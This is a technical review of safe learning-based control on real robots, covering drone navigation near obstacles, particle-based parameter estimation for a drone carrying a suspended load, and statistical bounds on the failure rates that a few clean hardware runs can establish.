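In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-rotor drone to fly to a target between upright cylinders. The policy receives the exact position and radius of every cylinder. In the training simulator, the drone reaches any commanded rotation rate within one step and experiences no air drag.

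Their safety constraint emphasises the most dangerous moment of a flight. Each step has a cost c that rises as the drone approaches a cylinder and levels off at 2 if it goes deep inside. The method combines the steps as

C = (1/κ) × log(average of e^(κc))

With κ = 20, a flight with 99 steps of cost 0 and one step of cost 1 has C = 0.77, while its ordinary average cost is 0.01. A long safe stretch therefore offsets a near-collision less than it would under an average.

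In 10,240 simulated flights with an obstacle in the way, the drone always reached its target, and its centre entered a cylinder in 0.44% of them. In one flight out of 20, it passed within 1.8 cm of a cylinder or went inside. An earlier method with a fixed collision penalty kept at least 66.5 cm away in 95% of flights, but it followed the desired speed less well and flew less smoothly. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of cylinders to eight and narrowed the gaps, their drone still reached its target in 99.0% of flights, but in one out of 20 its centre went at least 19 cm into a cylinder. The earlier method reached the target in only 58.3% of these flights.

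Because the policy flies so close to the cylinders, even small simulator errors can matter. Tan and colleagues moved their policy to Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, where it ran with PX4, the flight-control software they also used on the real drone. Across 100 flights, the average deepest incursion into a cylinder rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. The error in following the desired speed grew by only 13%, so someone checking only flight performance would have missed most of the change. Tan and colleagues suggest that unmodelled noise and a different response from the low-level controller caused the change.

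The average corresponds to a total incursion of 1,880 mm over the 100 flights. No incursion is deeper than 97.1 mm, so at least 20 flights must have entered a cylinder.

Tan and colleagues flew ten of these 100 test cases on the real drone and found no incursions. They then flew a harder course with 12 legs between four cylinders, where the narrowest corridor was 1.01 m wide. The drone reached all 12 targets, but on one leg it went 8 cm into a cylinder. The cylinders existed only in the policy's input, and physical objects approximated them. Tan and colleagues measured clearance from the drone's centre, so a flight could count as safe even if a rotor would have hit a real cylinder.

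They propose to account for the gap between simulators by enlarging the cylinders by a fixed margin during training. Because the policy takes each radius as an input, an engineer could also enlarge the cylinders in flight without retraining. They report no flights with such a margin.

A 10 cm margin would exceed every incursion in the 100 Gazebo flights and the real drone's 8 cm incursion, but it would need to be larger to allow for the drone's width. Even 10 cm on each side would narrow the corridor from 1.01 m to 0.81 m. The drone might fly differently in the tighter space, which could change its incursions.

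The required margin also depends on speed. If the real drone responds 0.1 seconds later than the simulated one, it travels an extra 10 cm at 1 m/s, the top horizontal speed the training commands allow. At 3 m/s it travels an extra 30 cm. A margin measured in slow flight may therefore be too small for fast flight, even if the delay stays the same.

### What a few clean runs can establish

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. For high values of p, a clean record would be very unlikely. Ruling out every p for which its chance is below 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure probability:

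p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The real drone's ten clean flights are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. In Gazebo, at least 20% of flights entered a cylinder. If the real drone failed 20% of the time, it would still have about an 11% chance of completing ten clean flights, so the ten flights do not show that it is safer than the simulated one. On the harder course, the drone failed on one of 12 legs. The corresponding upper bound is 34%, but this treats the legs as independent, and the drone flew them as one continuous circuit.

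The same bound applies to the proposed margin. If the margin equals the deepest of 100 incursions, up to 3% of further flights could still go deeper, at 95% confidence. This holds only for flights in Gazebo under the same conditions, and only if adding the margin does not change the incursions.

For the quadruped, the bound applies to falls. As and colleagues trained five policies per setting and ran each one ten times. A SPiDR policy that never fell in its ten runs could still have a fall rate of up to 26%. RAMU's 12% success rate must be an average over several policies, because ten runs of one policy could not produce it. If all five SPiDR policies completed their ten runs without falling, the bound for the 50 runs together is 5.8%. But runs of the same policy share its weaknesses, so someone who trains a new policy has only five earlier policies to judge by. Even if none of those five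 fell, up to 45% of new policies could be prone to falling.

The bound does not apply directly to the cost budgets, which limit only an average. Suppose the quadruped's joints were near their limits in 5% of the steps, averaged over ten runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent outcomes between 0 and 1, guarantees with 95% confidence only that the true average is below 44%. Similar results from run to run would suggest a much lower upper limit on the true average, but only if no rare runs have a very high cost. Such runs are plausible for the race car because a fast crash has such a high cost. If the car crashed in 5% of runs, five trials would include no crashes 77% of the time.

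A few hardware runs can show convincingly that a policy is unsafe, if the violations are large and repeated, but they cannot show convincingly that it is safe. If a policy exceeded its limit in ten runs out of ten, the same calculation would show with 95% confidence that it does so at least 74% of the time.

Bringing the bound on the failure rate below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, under conditions that match those in which the robot will work. Simulated runs are easier to collect, and engineers can use them to verify a policy statistically before testing it with disturbances on hardware, but they bound the failure rate only in the simulator. Engineers also have to restart the count whenever they change λ, the controller gains or the safety margin, because each change produces a different closed-loop system.

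## Hardware experiment: a drone that estimates its load with and without damping

Vahs and colleagues flew a small drone with a load hanging from a cable, and the drone's controller had to learn the cable's length in flight. In one setting the controller's model assumed that the load's swing was undamped, and in the other the controller estimated the damping too. The learned length was too long when the model ignored damping and too short when it included damping, but the drone hit nothing in either setting.

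Their controller, Parameter-Robust Model Predictive Path Integral control (PRMPPI), plans during the flight instead of using a policy trained in advance. Thirty times a second, it simulates many possible sequences of actions with its model and carries out the first action of the plan it selects. A force missing from the model can therefore bias the belief about the parameters, and it can also make the predicted motion wrong even when the parameters are right.

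### Moving the guesses instead of reweighting them

PRMPPI represents its belief as a set of particles, each a guess at the unknown parameters, such as a cable length of 0.55 m. An ordinary particle filter keeps the guesses fixed and gives more weight to those that predict the motion well. After several updates, a few guesses may carry nearly all the weight.

Vahs and colleagues instead move the guesses, with a method that Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, introduced. Each particle θ_i moves by

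θ_i ← θ_i + ε × average over all particles θ_j of [ k(θ_j, θ_i) × s(θ_j) + slope of k(θ_j, θ_i) in θ_j ]

Here ε is a step size, and s is the slope of the logarithm of the probability that the particles should represent. The kernel k is close to 1 when two particles are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. The first term moves a particle towards more probable values, using its neighbours' slopes as well as its own. The second term pushes it away from its neighbours, so the particles don't all gather at the peak. With a single particle, the push disappears and the method climbs towards the most probable value.

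In PRMPPI, the target is the old belief times the likelihood of the latest motion, as in Bayes' rule. The program can ignore the rule's denominator because it is constant and so has no slope. The slope of the likelihood depends on the prediction error. If the load accelerates less than a particle predicts, and a longer cable would lower the prediction, the particle moves to a greater cable length. An unmodelled damping force that reduces the measured acceleration therefore increases the estimated cable length.

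The old belief is only a set of points, which has no slope either, so the program replaces each point with a small bell curve and adds up the curves. This smoothing widens the belief slightly before every new measurement, so old measurements gradually lose influence. With 100 points and the rule of thumb that Vahs and colleagues use for the width of the curves, a bell-shaped belief about one parameter would stop narrowing once it was as precise as six or seven equally informative measurements could make it (calculated for this report, assuming exact updates). An exact Bayesian belief would keep narrowing, and if the model lacked a force, it would narrow around the wrong value. The smoothing may therefore help keep the true value within the range the belief covers.

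Vahs and colleagues chose the Stein update to keep the particles diverse, but it doesn't always do so. In a test in *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2021) with a single parameter and five separate peaks, every particle ended in the peak nearest its starting point. That would matter if two quite different cable lengths explained the drone's motion about equally well. *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) reports that the standard update severely underestimates the spread of a belief with many dimensions, but this matters less for a drone with one or three unknowns.

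### Ten draws and a 90% requirement

To plan, the program adds random noise to its previous plan to make hundreds of variants. It simulates each one and computes a cost J, which is high if the drone strays from its path. The new plan is a weighted average of the variants:

weight of variant m = exp(−(J_m − J_min)/β) / (sum of the same expression over all variants)

With β = 1, three variants with costs of 10, 11 and 15 get weights of 73%, 27% and less than 1%. This is ordinary model predictive path integral control, which has no built-in way to enforce a safety limit.

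PRMPPI simulates every variant under ten sets of parameters drawn from the belief. In each simulation it records the smallest safety margin, which is negative if the drone or load enters a forbidden region. The smallest of the ten margins is the variant's robustness, R. PRMPPI adds a very large penalty to any variant with a negative R.

Conformal prediction, which obtains probability statements by ranking samples, links the ten draws to the 90% chance constraint. Suppose that length is the only unknown and that a longer cable is always more dangerous. The program draws ten lengths and accepts a plan only if it is safe for all of them. If the true length is like an eleventh draw from the same belief, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the longest. The true length therefore exceeds all ten draws with probability 1/11, or about 9%. Nine draws would give exactly 10%. Ranking the safety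 margins instead of the lengths extends the argument to any number of parameters.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this probability is an average over many sets of draws. A particular set may contain only short lengths. By a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the longest of ten draws covers less than 74% of the belief in about one set out of 20. PRMPPI makes new draws at every step, so an unlucky set directly affects only one decision, but the resulting plan is the starting point for the next decision.

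The ranking argument in the theorem of Vahs and colleagues applies to a plan chosen without looking at the draws, but their algorithm uses the same ten draws to optimise the plan and to check it. This does no harm in the length-only example, since the optimiser can at best find a plan that just clears the longest draw. With three unknowns, it could find a plan that is safe for the ten combinations drawn but unsafe for others in between. Checking the final plan on ten fresh draws would remove this dependence. The 90% also applies to only one plan up to its horizon, whereas a flight consists of thousands of overlapping plans.

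### A backup that uses the same model

If every variant is unsafe, they all incur the penalty, so it can't guide the optimiser towards a safe plan. Vahs and colleagues therefore optimise a backup plan in parallel, which ignores the task and only maximises R. In their simulations, the program generates 500 variants of each plan at every step. It computes one candidate for the main plan from each set of variants and keeps the one with the lower objective value. If that candidate's R is positive, the drone carries out the candidate's first action. Otherwise, the drone carries out the backup's first action, and the backup becomes the starting point for the next main plan.

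PRMPPI's backup is the safest plan the search has found, not a controller that an engineer has already shown to be safe, and the program uses it even if the backup's own R is negative. The backup relies on the same model and belief as the main plan, so if the model lacks a force, neither plan accounts for it. Switching to the backup then helps only as far as the extra margin covers the error.

### Simulations with wrong masses

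Vahs and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation benchmark called safe-control-gym. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole and stop at a boundary that neither the cart nor the pole may cross. The masses of the cart and pole varied by up to 10% from nominal values. In the other task, a drone follows a circle that extends past a height limit it must respect. The drone's mass and moment of inertia varied by up to 50%. Each of the 100 simulations repeated the task three times, so the controller had time to learn.

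| Controller | Cart: safe runs | Cart: tracking error | Drone: safe runs | Drone: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters known | 100 of 100 | 0.56 | 100 of 100 | 0.15 |
| Fixed nominal parameters | 64 of 100 | 1.37 | 10 of 100 | 0.16 |
| Fixed broad belief | 100 of 100 | 5.57 | 74 of 100 | 0.41 |
| Residual model, updated between repeats | 100 of 100 | 0.73 | 78 of 100 | 0.38 |
| PRMPPI with a Gaussian belief | 100 of 100 | 0.60 | 97 of 100 | 0.24 |
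| PRMPPI | 100 of 100 | 0.59 | 100 of 100 | 0.17 |

With fixed nominal parameters, the drone tracked its path almost as well as with the true ones, but it broke the safety limit in 90 of 100 runs. The path runs into the forbidden height, so the drone has to fly close to the limit, where a small error in the predicted height can probably take it across.

The results with the fixed broad belief show that more uncertainty does not always mean more safety. On the cart, this belief made the controller extremely cautious. It had no violations, but its tracking error was about ten times that of the controller with the true parameters. On the drone, it failed in 26 runs. Vahs and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of stabilising such different drones with one plan. The lightest weighs 13.5 g and the heaviest 40.5 g, so a thrust that just holds up the heaviest would accelerate the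 lightest upwards at twice the acceleration of gravity. If the belief narrows during the flight, one plan no longer has to stabilise such different drones.

The residual model, which used Gaussian process regression, learned only after each repeat. Vahs and colleagues suspect that on the second repeat the drone flew a slightly different path, for which the model had no data. PRMPPI estimated the parameters directly, and its final estimates were 99.5% accurate on average for the drone and 90.7% for the cart. The cart's figure was possibly lower because the pole's mass barely affects the motion once the pole is upright.

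Smaller differences in these results may be due to chance. PRMPPI without the backup plan was safe in 97 of 100 drone runs, the same as the version with a Gaussian belief. If two equally safe versions had three failures between them, all three would occur in a given version about one time in eight. The backup plan made more difference when the drone could detect the height limits only within 40 cm, where it raised the number of safe runs from 86 to 95. But in that test the backup plan also assumed that undetected limits might lie within 40 cm, which may account for some of the improvement.

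Vahs and colleagues also varied the required probability of safety:

| Required probability | Draws per step | Safe runs | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 97 of 100 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 of 100 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 20 | 99 of 100 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.19 |

Even the 80% setting gave 97 safe runs, so the rule was conservative here. Planning took less than 12 milliseconds per step in every setting, within the 20 milliseconds available at 50 steps a second, but it ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

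All of these runs contain only parametric mismatch, because the masses and the moment of inertia are terms in the controller's model. They do not test what happens when the model omits a force.

### The drone and its load

The hardware was a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized drone with four rotors, weighing 41.1 g. It carried a 23 g load on a 0.52 m cable. The load was more than half the drone's weight and affected the flight so much that its built-in position controllers could not keep the drone stable. A tracking system measured the positions of the drone and the load. The drone flew laps of a 1.5 m square around three obstacles, with the safety requirement at 90%. It could take shortcuts beneath the first obstacle and above the second only if the controller's estimate of the cable length was good enough.

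In the model, the drone and load are two points joined by a massless cable that cannot stretch, and the drone achieves any commanded acceleration. The model leaves out aerodynamic forces and the details of the low-level flight control. Vahs and colleagues found that air blown down by the rotors considerably affected the swinging load. Because this force is hard to model, they approximated it with two damping terms, one for each direction of swing, that are proportional to speed.

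In the first setting, they fixed both damping coefficients at zero and estimated only the length, starting from a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.9 m. The real load swung less than the undamped model predicted. The controller could account for this only by changing its length estimate, and it settled on one that was too long, the same direction of error derived earlier for a decaying pendulum. The drone never took the shortcuts, so it followed its path less accurately.

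In the second setting, the controller estimated the length and both damping coefficients together. After one lap, the drone began to fly beneath the first obstacle. After the second lap, with the estimated length below 0.60 m, it also flew over the second obstacle. Its tracking improved from lap to lap, but the estimated length was now shorter than the true one, so adding the damping terms did not remove all of the error. Vahs and colleagues expected some error to remain because the model omits several other effects.

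Vahs and colleagues report no collisions in either setting. The safety margin stayed at or above zero, though it was small near the tight passages. The controller switched to the backup plan mainly around the third obstacle, where, they say, the simplified model and the pull of the load made many of the plans with the best objective values infeasible.

The tracking system could also have measured the cable length directly, as the distance between the drone and the load, and this would have exposed both errors. Vahs and colleagues deliberately treated the length as unknown, which makes it a useful test quantity. On a real job, measuring it would be a simple safeguard against a biased estimate, but most parameters, including the damping, are harder to check.

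### Why the drone stayed clear of the obstacles

In the first setting, the error happened to make the controller more cautious. The controller overestimated the cable's length, so it planned for a load that hung lower than the real one and presumably needed more vertical room than either shortcut seemed to offer. The algorithm does not ensure that omitting a force from the model will have this effect. As the earlier pendulum examples showed, the direction of the error depends on the manoeuvre and its danger on the task.

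The underestimate in the second setting is harder to dismiss, because the real load hung lower than most of the draws predicted. Vahs and colleagues attribute the drone's safety to the true length remaining within the support of the belief, meaning the range of values to which the belief gives some probability. Taken literally, this condition is weak, because the bell curves in the smoothed belief never quite reach zero and every length is therefore in the support.

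How much of the belief lies beyond the true length matters more. If that share is s, the chance that at least one of ten draws is as long as the real cable is 1 − (1 − s)^10:

| Share of the belief beyond the true length | Chance that at least one of ten draws reaches it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 10% |

An unbiased belief would put about half its probability above the true value. If that share were 20%, the test would still nearly meet its 90% requirement. If it were 5%, all the draws would be too short in more than half of the control steps. The paper plots the belief but doesn't give this share, so the margin for error is unclear.

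Two other features of the set-up probably helped. The controller made new draws 30 times a second, and a single long draw could trigger a switch to the backup. The next main plan then started from that backup. Even if only 5% of draws were long enough, a whole second without one would be extremely unlikely. The tracking system also supplied the load's real position at every step, so prediction errors could build up only over one planning horizon. A drone that had to infer its load's position would not have that correction.

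### What the 90% guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that the parameters are drawn from their true distribution. A single drone has only one cable length, so this distribution refers to an imagined population of drones whose lengths follow the starting belief and whose motion follows the model. Among the drones in this population that moved exactly as the real one did, the lengths would have the distribution given by Bayes' rule. If the model leaves out damping, the real drone does not belong to this population, and the assumption fails.

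According to Vahs and colleagues, the finite number of particles could make the guarantee slightly conservative or cause occasional violations, but in practice the belief was accurate enough for the test to behave reliably. They suggest that future work combine error bounds for finite sets of particles with robust conformal prediction. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses that technique to predict whether a system will break a safety rule. The engineer states a limit ε on how far the real distribution may differ from the sampled one, and the method applies a stricter test to compensate.

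Suppose the two distributions never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any event. To guarantee 90% safety with ε = 0.05, the plan has to meet a 95% requirement under the belief, which takes 19 draws instead of nine. With ε = 0.1 it would have to meet 100%, and no finite number of draws is enough. A belief concentrated on the wrong length differs from the correct one by nearly 1, so tightening the requirement can compensate for small errors in the particles but not for a large bias from a missing force. Someone also has to supply ε, which cannot be determined from the belief alone.

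### A damping estimate outside its starting range

The damping estimate shows that PRMPPI's belief is not exactly Bayesian. Vahs and colleagues did not know the true damping, so they started with a uniform belief between 0 and 0.1, but the particles settled around 0.15. This is impossible under Bayes' rule, because a value that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the data. An exact belief would have concentrated just below 0.1.

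The particles could leave the range because of how the program updates them. Once it replaces the starting particles with bell curves, some probability falls beyond the edge at 0.1, and the data can then pull particles towards that region. The Stein update doesn't enforce a boundary either. Shi, Liu and Mackey (2021) point out in *Sampling with Mirrored Stein Operators* that ordinary Stein updates can push particles outside the range where the target distribution is defined. Their alternative keeps every particle inside by moving the particles in transformed coordinates and mapping them back.

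For this drone, keeping the particles inside the starting range would have been worse. With damping capped at 0.1, the model would have accounted for less of the lost swing, and the length estimate might have shifted to make up for the rest. Vahs and colleagues present the particles' move outside the range as a recovery from a misspecified starting range. But particles that can leave the range could also reach a negative mass or a negative damping coefficient, which would make the simulated swing grow by itself. A plan tested against such values would get a meaningless safety score.

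In *Dual Online Stein Variational Inference for Control and Dynamics*, Barcelos, Lambert and colleagues (2021) developed a forerunner of this controller that had no safety constraints. They suggest estimating the logarithm of any parameter that must be positive, which would prevent negative damping and still allow values above 0.1. Their controller also treats everything missing from the model as random noise with a fixed normal distribution. They acknowledge that the real error is correlated over time and hard to estimate, and say they make this assumption to keep the calculation feasible.

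The damping coefficient of 0.15 is also hard to interpret physically. The paper gives it in kg·m²/s, the unit of torque per unit of angular speed. For a 23 g load on a 0.52 m cable, that would mean a damping rate of about 24 per second. A freely hanging load stops oscillating once the damping rate reaches about 8.7 per second, so at 24 it would only creep back towards the vertical, yet the real load visibly swings. Either the model scales the coefficient differently from what the unit implies, or the coefficient compensates for other effects missing from the model. Telling which would require a separate measurement of the damping.

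### One drone and an unknown number of flights

Vahs and colleagues do not report how many flights they made in each setting, so we cannot use the earlier bound for clean runs to put a number on the failure rate here. Laps within one flight would add less evidence than separate flights because they share a belief, battery and calibration.

The paper also reports no hardware flights with fixed nominal parameters, with a fixed broad belief or without the backup plan. The flights therefore cannot show which part of PRMPPI prevented collisions, or whether a simpler controller would have hit anything on this course. The two settings differ only in the damping terms, so comparing their length estimates is more informative than the collision record. This comparison supports the explanation that missing damping lengthened the estimate on this drone, although the later underestimate suggests that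 other omitted forces biased it too.

The closest earlier hardware test, by Barcelos and colleagues, used a wheeled robot instead of a drone and had no safety constraint to measure. They drove the robot in a circle and placed a load of about 5.3 kg on its rear halfway through. Their model contained neither mass nor friction, so the controller could not estimate the change directly and instead estimated a shift in the point about which the robot turns. The robot followed the circle better than it did with a fixed estimate, which shows that a parameter can usefully stand in for an effect missing from the model. They also ran a simulation with obstacles, using a model that included mass, in which the robot's mass rose from 2 to 3 kg. The adaptive controller avoided collisions, while one that assumed a fixed mass crashed in a third of 20 episodes.

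Neither hardware test covers the case that matters most for safety, where leaving a force out of the model makes the robot overconfident. Researchers could create that case on the Crazyflie by changing the task. They could leave damping out of the model, let the length estimate settle too high, and then have the drone lower a fragile load and release it when the estimated length indicates that the load has reached the ground. The load would still be in the air, so the same overestimate that kept the drone away from the obstacles could cause the drone to violate a safety limit on how far the load may fall.

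## Hardware experiments: other ways of adapting after deployment

The drone with a suspended load could adjust only its estimates of a few named parameters. In other experiments, robots learned a correction to a physical model, a complete model of their own motion, a short code for the current conditions, or new policy weights. One method only chooses among policies trained beforehand. These methods differ in how well they can account for an unmodelled force and in whether anything prevents an unsafe action while the robot is still learning.

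### Correcting a physical model

The simplest correction is a manual adjustment by an engineer. In a 2017 study with the PR2, a two-armed research robot, researchers raised the torques by 30% to compensate for unmodelled friction. A fixed percentage suits dry friction poorly, because dry friction resists large and small commands with about the same torque. A 30% increase adds 3 Nm to a 10 Nm command but only 0.3 Nm to a 1 Nm command.

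Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, had a drone learn its correction in flight. Their model covers vertical motion only:

vertical acceleration = k × thrust + c + d(altitude, vertical speed)

Measurements on the ground gave k and c, which includes gravity. The residual term d represents every force the rest of the equation leaves out. A Gaussian process learned d from flight data and gave a 95% interval for it at each altitude and speed. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability then found the states from which the drone could avoid the floor and ceiling under the worst force in that interval. A reinforcement learning controller could act without restriction inside this safe set, and a safety controller took over at the edge.

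This protects the drone only if the interval contains the real force d, so the program recalculated the probability that it did as new measurements came in. If the probability fell below a threshold, the safety controller took over even when the drone was well inside the safe set.

In one flight, the program computed too large a safe set from the first 10 seconds of data. The drone soon measured forces near the edge of the interval, and the safety controller repeatedly kept it from descending. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a smaller safe set and the drone went back to following its path near the floor.

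In another flight, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan after about 45 seconds. The fan stood on the floor, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The safety analysis allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 m/s² in either direction. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it the safety controller kept the drone out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

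The theory assumes that d depends only on the drone's state, so it does not cover a fan that someone switches on mid-flight. Fisac and colleagues describe the check's guarantee as strictly local, but they take its success here as evidence that it also works as a best effort. It helped that climbing took the drone away from the wind. A failing battery would weaken the thrust at every altitude, so the drone could not escape the problem by moving.

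### SOOPER: learning a whole model with a backup policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physical equation with a learned model of the whole motion. Its method, SOOPER ("Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL"), starts with a conservative backup policy, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. The simulated tests used backups trained with SPiDR. SOOPER then alternates between hardware runs, which provide data, and training inside the learned model, which improves the policy for the next run.

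The model is an ensemble of neural networks that each predict the next state. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. SOOPER uses the standard deviation of these predictions, σ, as its measure of uncertainty.

During a run, the program checks each action that the new policy proposes. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then leaving the rest of the run to the backup, with an extra penalty of λσ at every step. The robot takes the proposed action at step t only if

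discounted cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a) < d

where d is the cost budget. Otherwise the backup chooses the action. Suppose the budget is 5 and the car has already accumulated a cost of 2. If the second term is 2.5 for a proposed action, the total is 4.5 and the car takes it. If the second term is 3.5, the total is 5.5 and the backup drives. The new policy can therefore use up only the part of the budget that the backup is not expected to need.

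Training inside the model follows the same rule. A simulated run ends when the backup would take over, and the policy receives a low estimate of the reward that the backup would still have earned. If that estimate is 3 and the policy could earn 6 by staying within the rule, it learns to do so. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early ending in two simulated tasks, costs remained high because the policy got no signal that it was triggering the backup.

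Training also adds a reward for visiting states where σ is large, which makes exploration optimistic. On the robot, the same uncertainty counts as a penalty instead. As data reduce σ, the rule allows actions that it previously blocked, and the robot can take faster or shorter routes.

### What SOOPER's proof assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run, including the first. They also prove that the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of runs.

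The proof requires a backup policy that meets the budget under every version of the dynamics that the engineer considers possible at the start. From every state, the backup's expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. If the backup comes from a simulator, the possible dynamics are the simulator's predictions plus or minus a stated limit on the sim-to-real gap. The engineer therefore still has to know roughly how wrong the simulator can be, as with the worst-case methods for fixed policies.

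The other assumptions concern the learned model. The real motion must lie within a fixed multiple β of σ from the model's prediction at every state and action. The noise must be independent and Gaussian, and the dynamics must be smooth, with known limits on how quickly they change and how complicated they are.

A model of this kind largely avoids the missing-parameter problem. In the earlier pendulum example, the equation had no damping term, so the effect of damping biased the Bayesian estimate of the length. A flexible model has no length parameter to bias. It predicts acceleration as a smooth function of angle and speed, so it learns from the data how acceleration depends on speed, even if nobody suspected damping.

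But the model can learn only effects that depend on its inputs. A motor delay depends on earlier commands, so a model that receives only the current state and action cannot represent it unless the engineer adds recent commands to the state. Dry friction changes abruptly when a joint reverses direction, which violates the model's smoothness assumption. A draining battery changes the function being learned, so earlier data become misleading.

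The model's uncertainty estimates also have to be high where it lacks data. Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's estimates reliable in practice, but networks can all make the same wrong prediction, as SPiDR's simulators did in the example of the cart that coasts into a wall.

Even a perfect learned model would not make an unsafe backup safe. Suppose the cart's backup comes from the simulator with too much damping and, at 3 m/s, starts braking 1.6 m from the wall. The simulated cart stops in 1.52 m, but the real one needs 2.25 m and hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s. Handing over earlier doesn't help, because the backup still starts braking at the same point. Once the learned model is accurate, Q shows that the budget is at risk, but the rule can only switch to the backup.

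The penalty in the theorem is also too large for practical use. With γ = 0.99, six state variables, β = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the formula for λ gives at least 13,600 times the largest possible cost of one step. Almost any uncertainty would then trigger a switch to the backup. Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting in their experiments. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, increasing λ made the policy meet the budget more reliably but reduced its reward.

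### SOOPER on a race car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting obstacles and leaving the arena counted as costs, under the same rules as in the SPiDR experiments. The motors and the motion-capture system both introduced delays. The backup came from a simulator based on physical equations.

Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds. By the end, the car earned roughly twice the backup's reward, and its measured cost met the constraint throughout learning. They then repeated the experiment with a backup trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of real driving. The car again improved while meeting the constraint.

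These results are strong for learning on hardware because they include the runs in which the car was still learning. But Wendl and colleagues report the mean and standard error over five repetitions, so a repetition could have exceeded the budget even when the mean was within it. They used one car on one course, and their comparisons with other methods come from simulation.

The simulations included a car whose training simulator left out tyre forces, plus four other tasks with altered dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget during learning in all five. It also stayed within the budget when Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to a quarter of the largest allowed action, which violates the proof's assumption about noise. They had trained the backups without this noise. Their explanation is that the constraint can hold as long as the backup is conservative enough.

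SOOPER also needs someone to return the robot to a starting position after each run. Wendl and colleagues describe learning safely without such resets as an open problem.

### Latent codes

Other methods infer a latent code from recent motion, as Han and Feng's did in simulation. The code can represent a combination of effects that the engineer never named. But the networks learn to use the code in simulation, so it is most reliable for effects that resemble those in training.

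In *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a one-tenth-scale car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their method, SafeDPA, trains in a simulator with random drag forces. On the real car, a network converts recent states and actions into a code that both the policy and a dynamics model take as input. A safety filter based on a barrier function then changes the policy's action as little as necessary to keep the car in its safe set.

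Before the tests, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the dynamics model and the network that infers the code on about 20,000 steps of the real car driving in circles with nothing attached. They then measured the safety rate in three conditions:

| Method | Car alone | Dragging a box | Dragging a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| SafeDPA without fine-tuning | 34% | 70% | 45% |
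| Latent code with a collision penalty, no filter | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The paper's abstract claims a 300% increase in the safety rate under unseen disturbances. This matches the result for the chair, where the rate rose from 25% to 100%. Averaged over the three conditions, the rate rose from 33% to 88%, an increase of 165%. Fine-tuning helped a lot even though the data contained no dragged objects, so much of the benefit probably came from correcting errors in the model of the car itself.

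The box and chair were new to the car, but they slowed it in much the same way as the simulated drag forces, so the test gives little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of force. Even with nothing attached, a quarter of SafeDPA's runs were unsafe. The filter's guarantee requires a safety margin larger than the combined errors of the code and the dynamics model, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that exact limits on these errors are hard to establish.

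Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, use a latent code to represent what a robot has learned about an object. They call the code a belief, although it is a single list of numbers and not a probability distribution. In their method, SCOUT, one network proposes an action and another predicts its outcome, and both use the same code q. After each attempt, the program adjusts q to reduce the prediction error over the attempts so far:

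q ← q − α × slope of the mean squared prediction error in q

The networks' weights stay fixed on the robot, and α sets the step size. If an unevenly loaded bar tilts left when the robot lifts it, the prediction error moves q towards a centre of mass further left, and the robot grips further left next time. Training in simulation adjusts the networks so that updating q to improve the prediction also improves the next action.

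Li and colleagues tested SCOUT on a Franka arm that had to pick up or push a long box. A heavy object inside the box shifted the centre of mass to the left, the middle or the right. Over 120 trials, with at most ten attempts each, SCOUT needed an average of 2.2 attempts to pick up the box, compared with 3.3 for a policy that did not adapt. For pushing, the averages were 2.9 and 5.6. Both differences were statistically significant.

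To check whether q encodes the centre of mass, Li and colleagues froze SCOUT and trained a separate small network to recover the centre of mass from q alone. In held-out simulated trials, this network explained 98.2% of the variation when the robot picked up the bar and 96.5% when it pushed the bar. They then fitted a linear version and applied it to the real trials. Its estimates started at a common value and moved towards the true positions as the robot made more attempts.

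The simulated figures are somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues left out trials in which the robot failed and read q at the successful attempt, when it was most likely to be right. Recovering a quantity from q also doesn't prove that the policy uses that quantity. In a better test of whether it does, they adapted q on one simulated door and gave it to the policy for a different-looking door that opened the same way. Of the policy's 100 most heavily weighted proposals, 91% had the right direction, compared with 89% when q came from the same door and 26% without adaptation.

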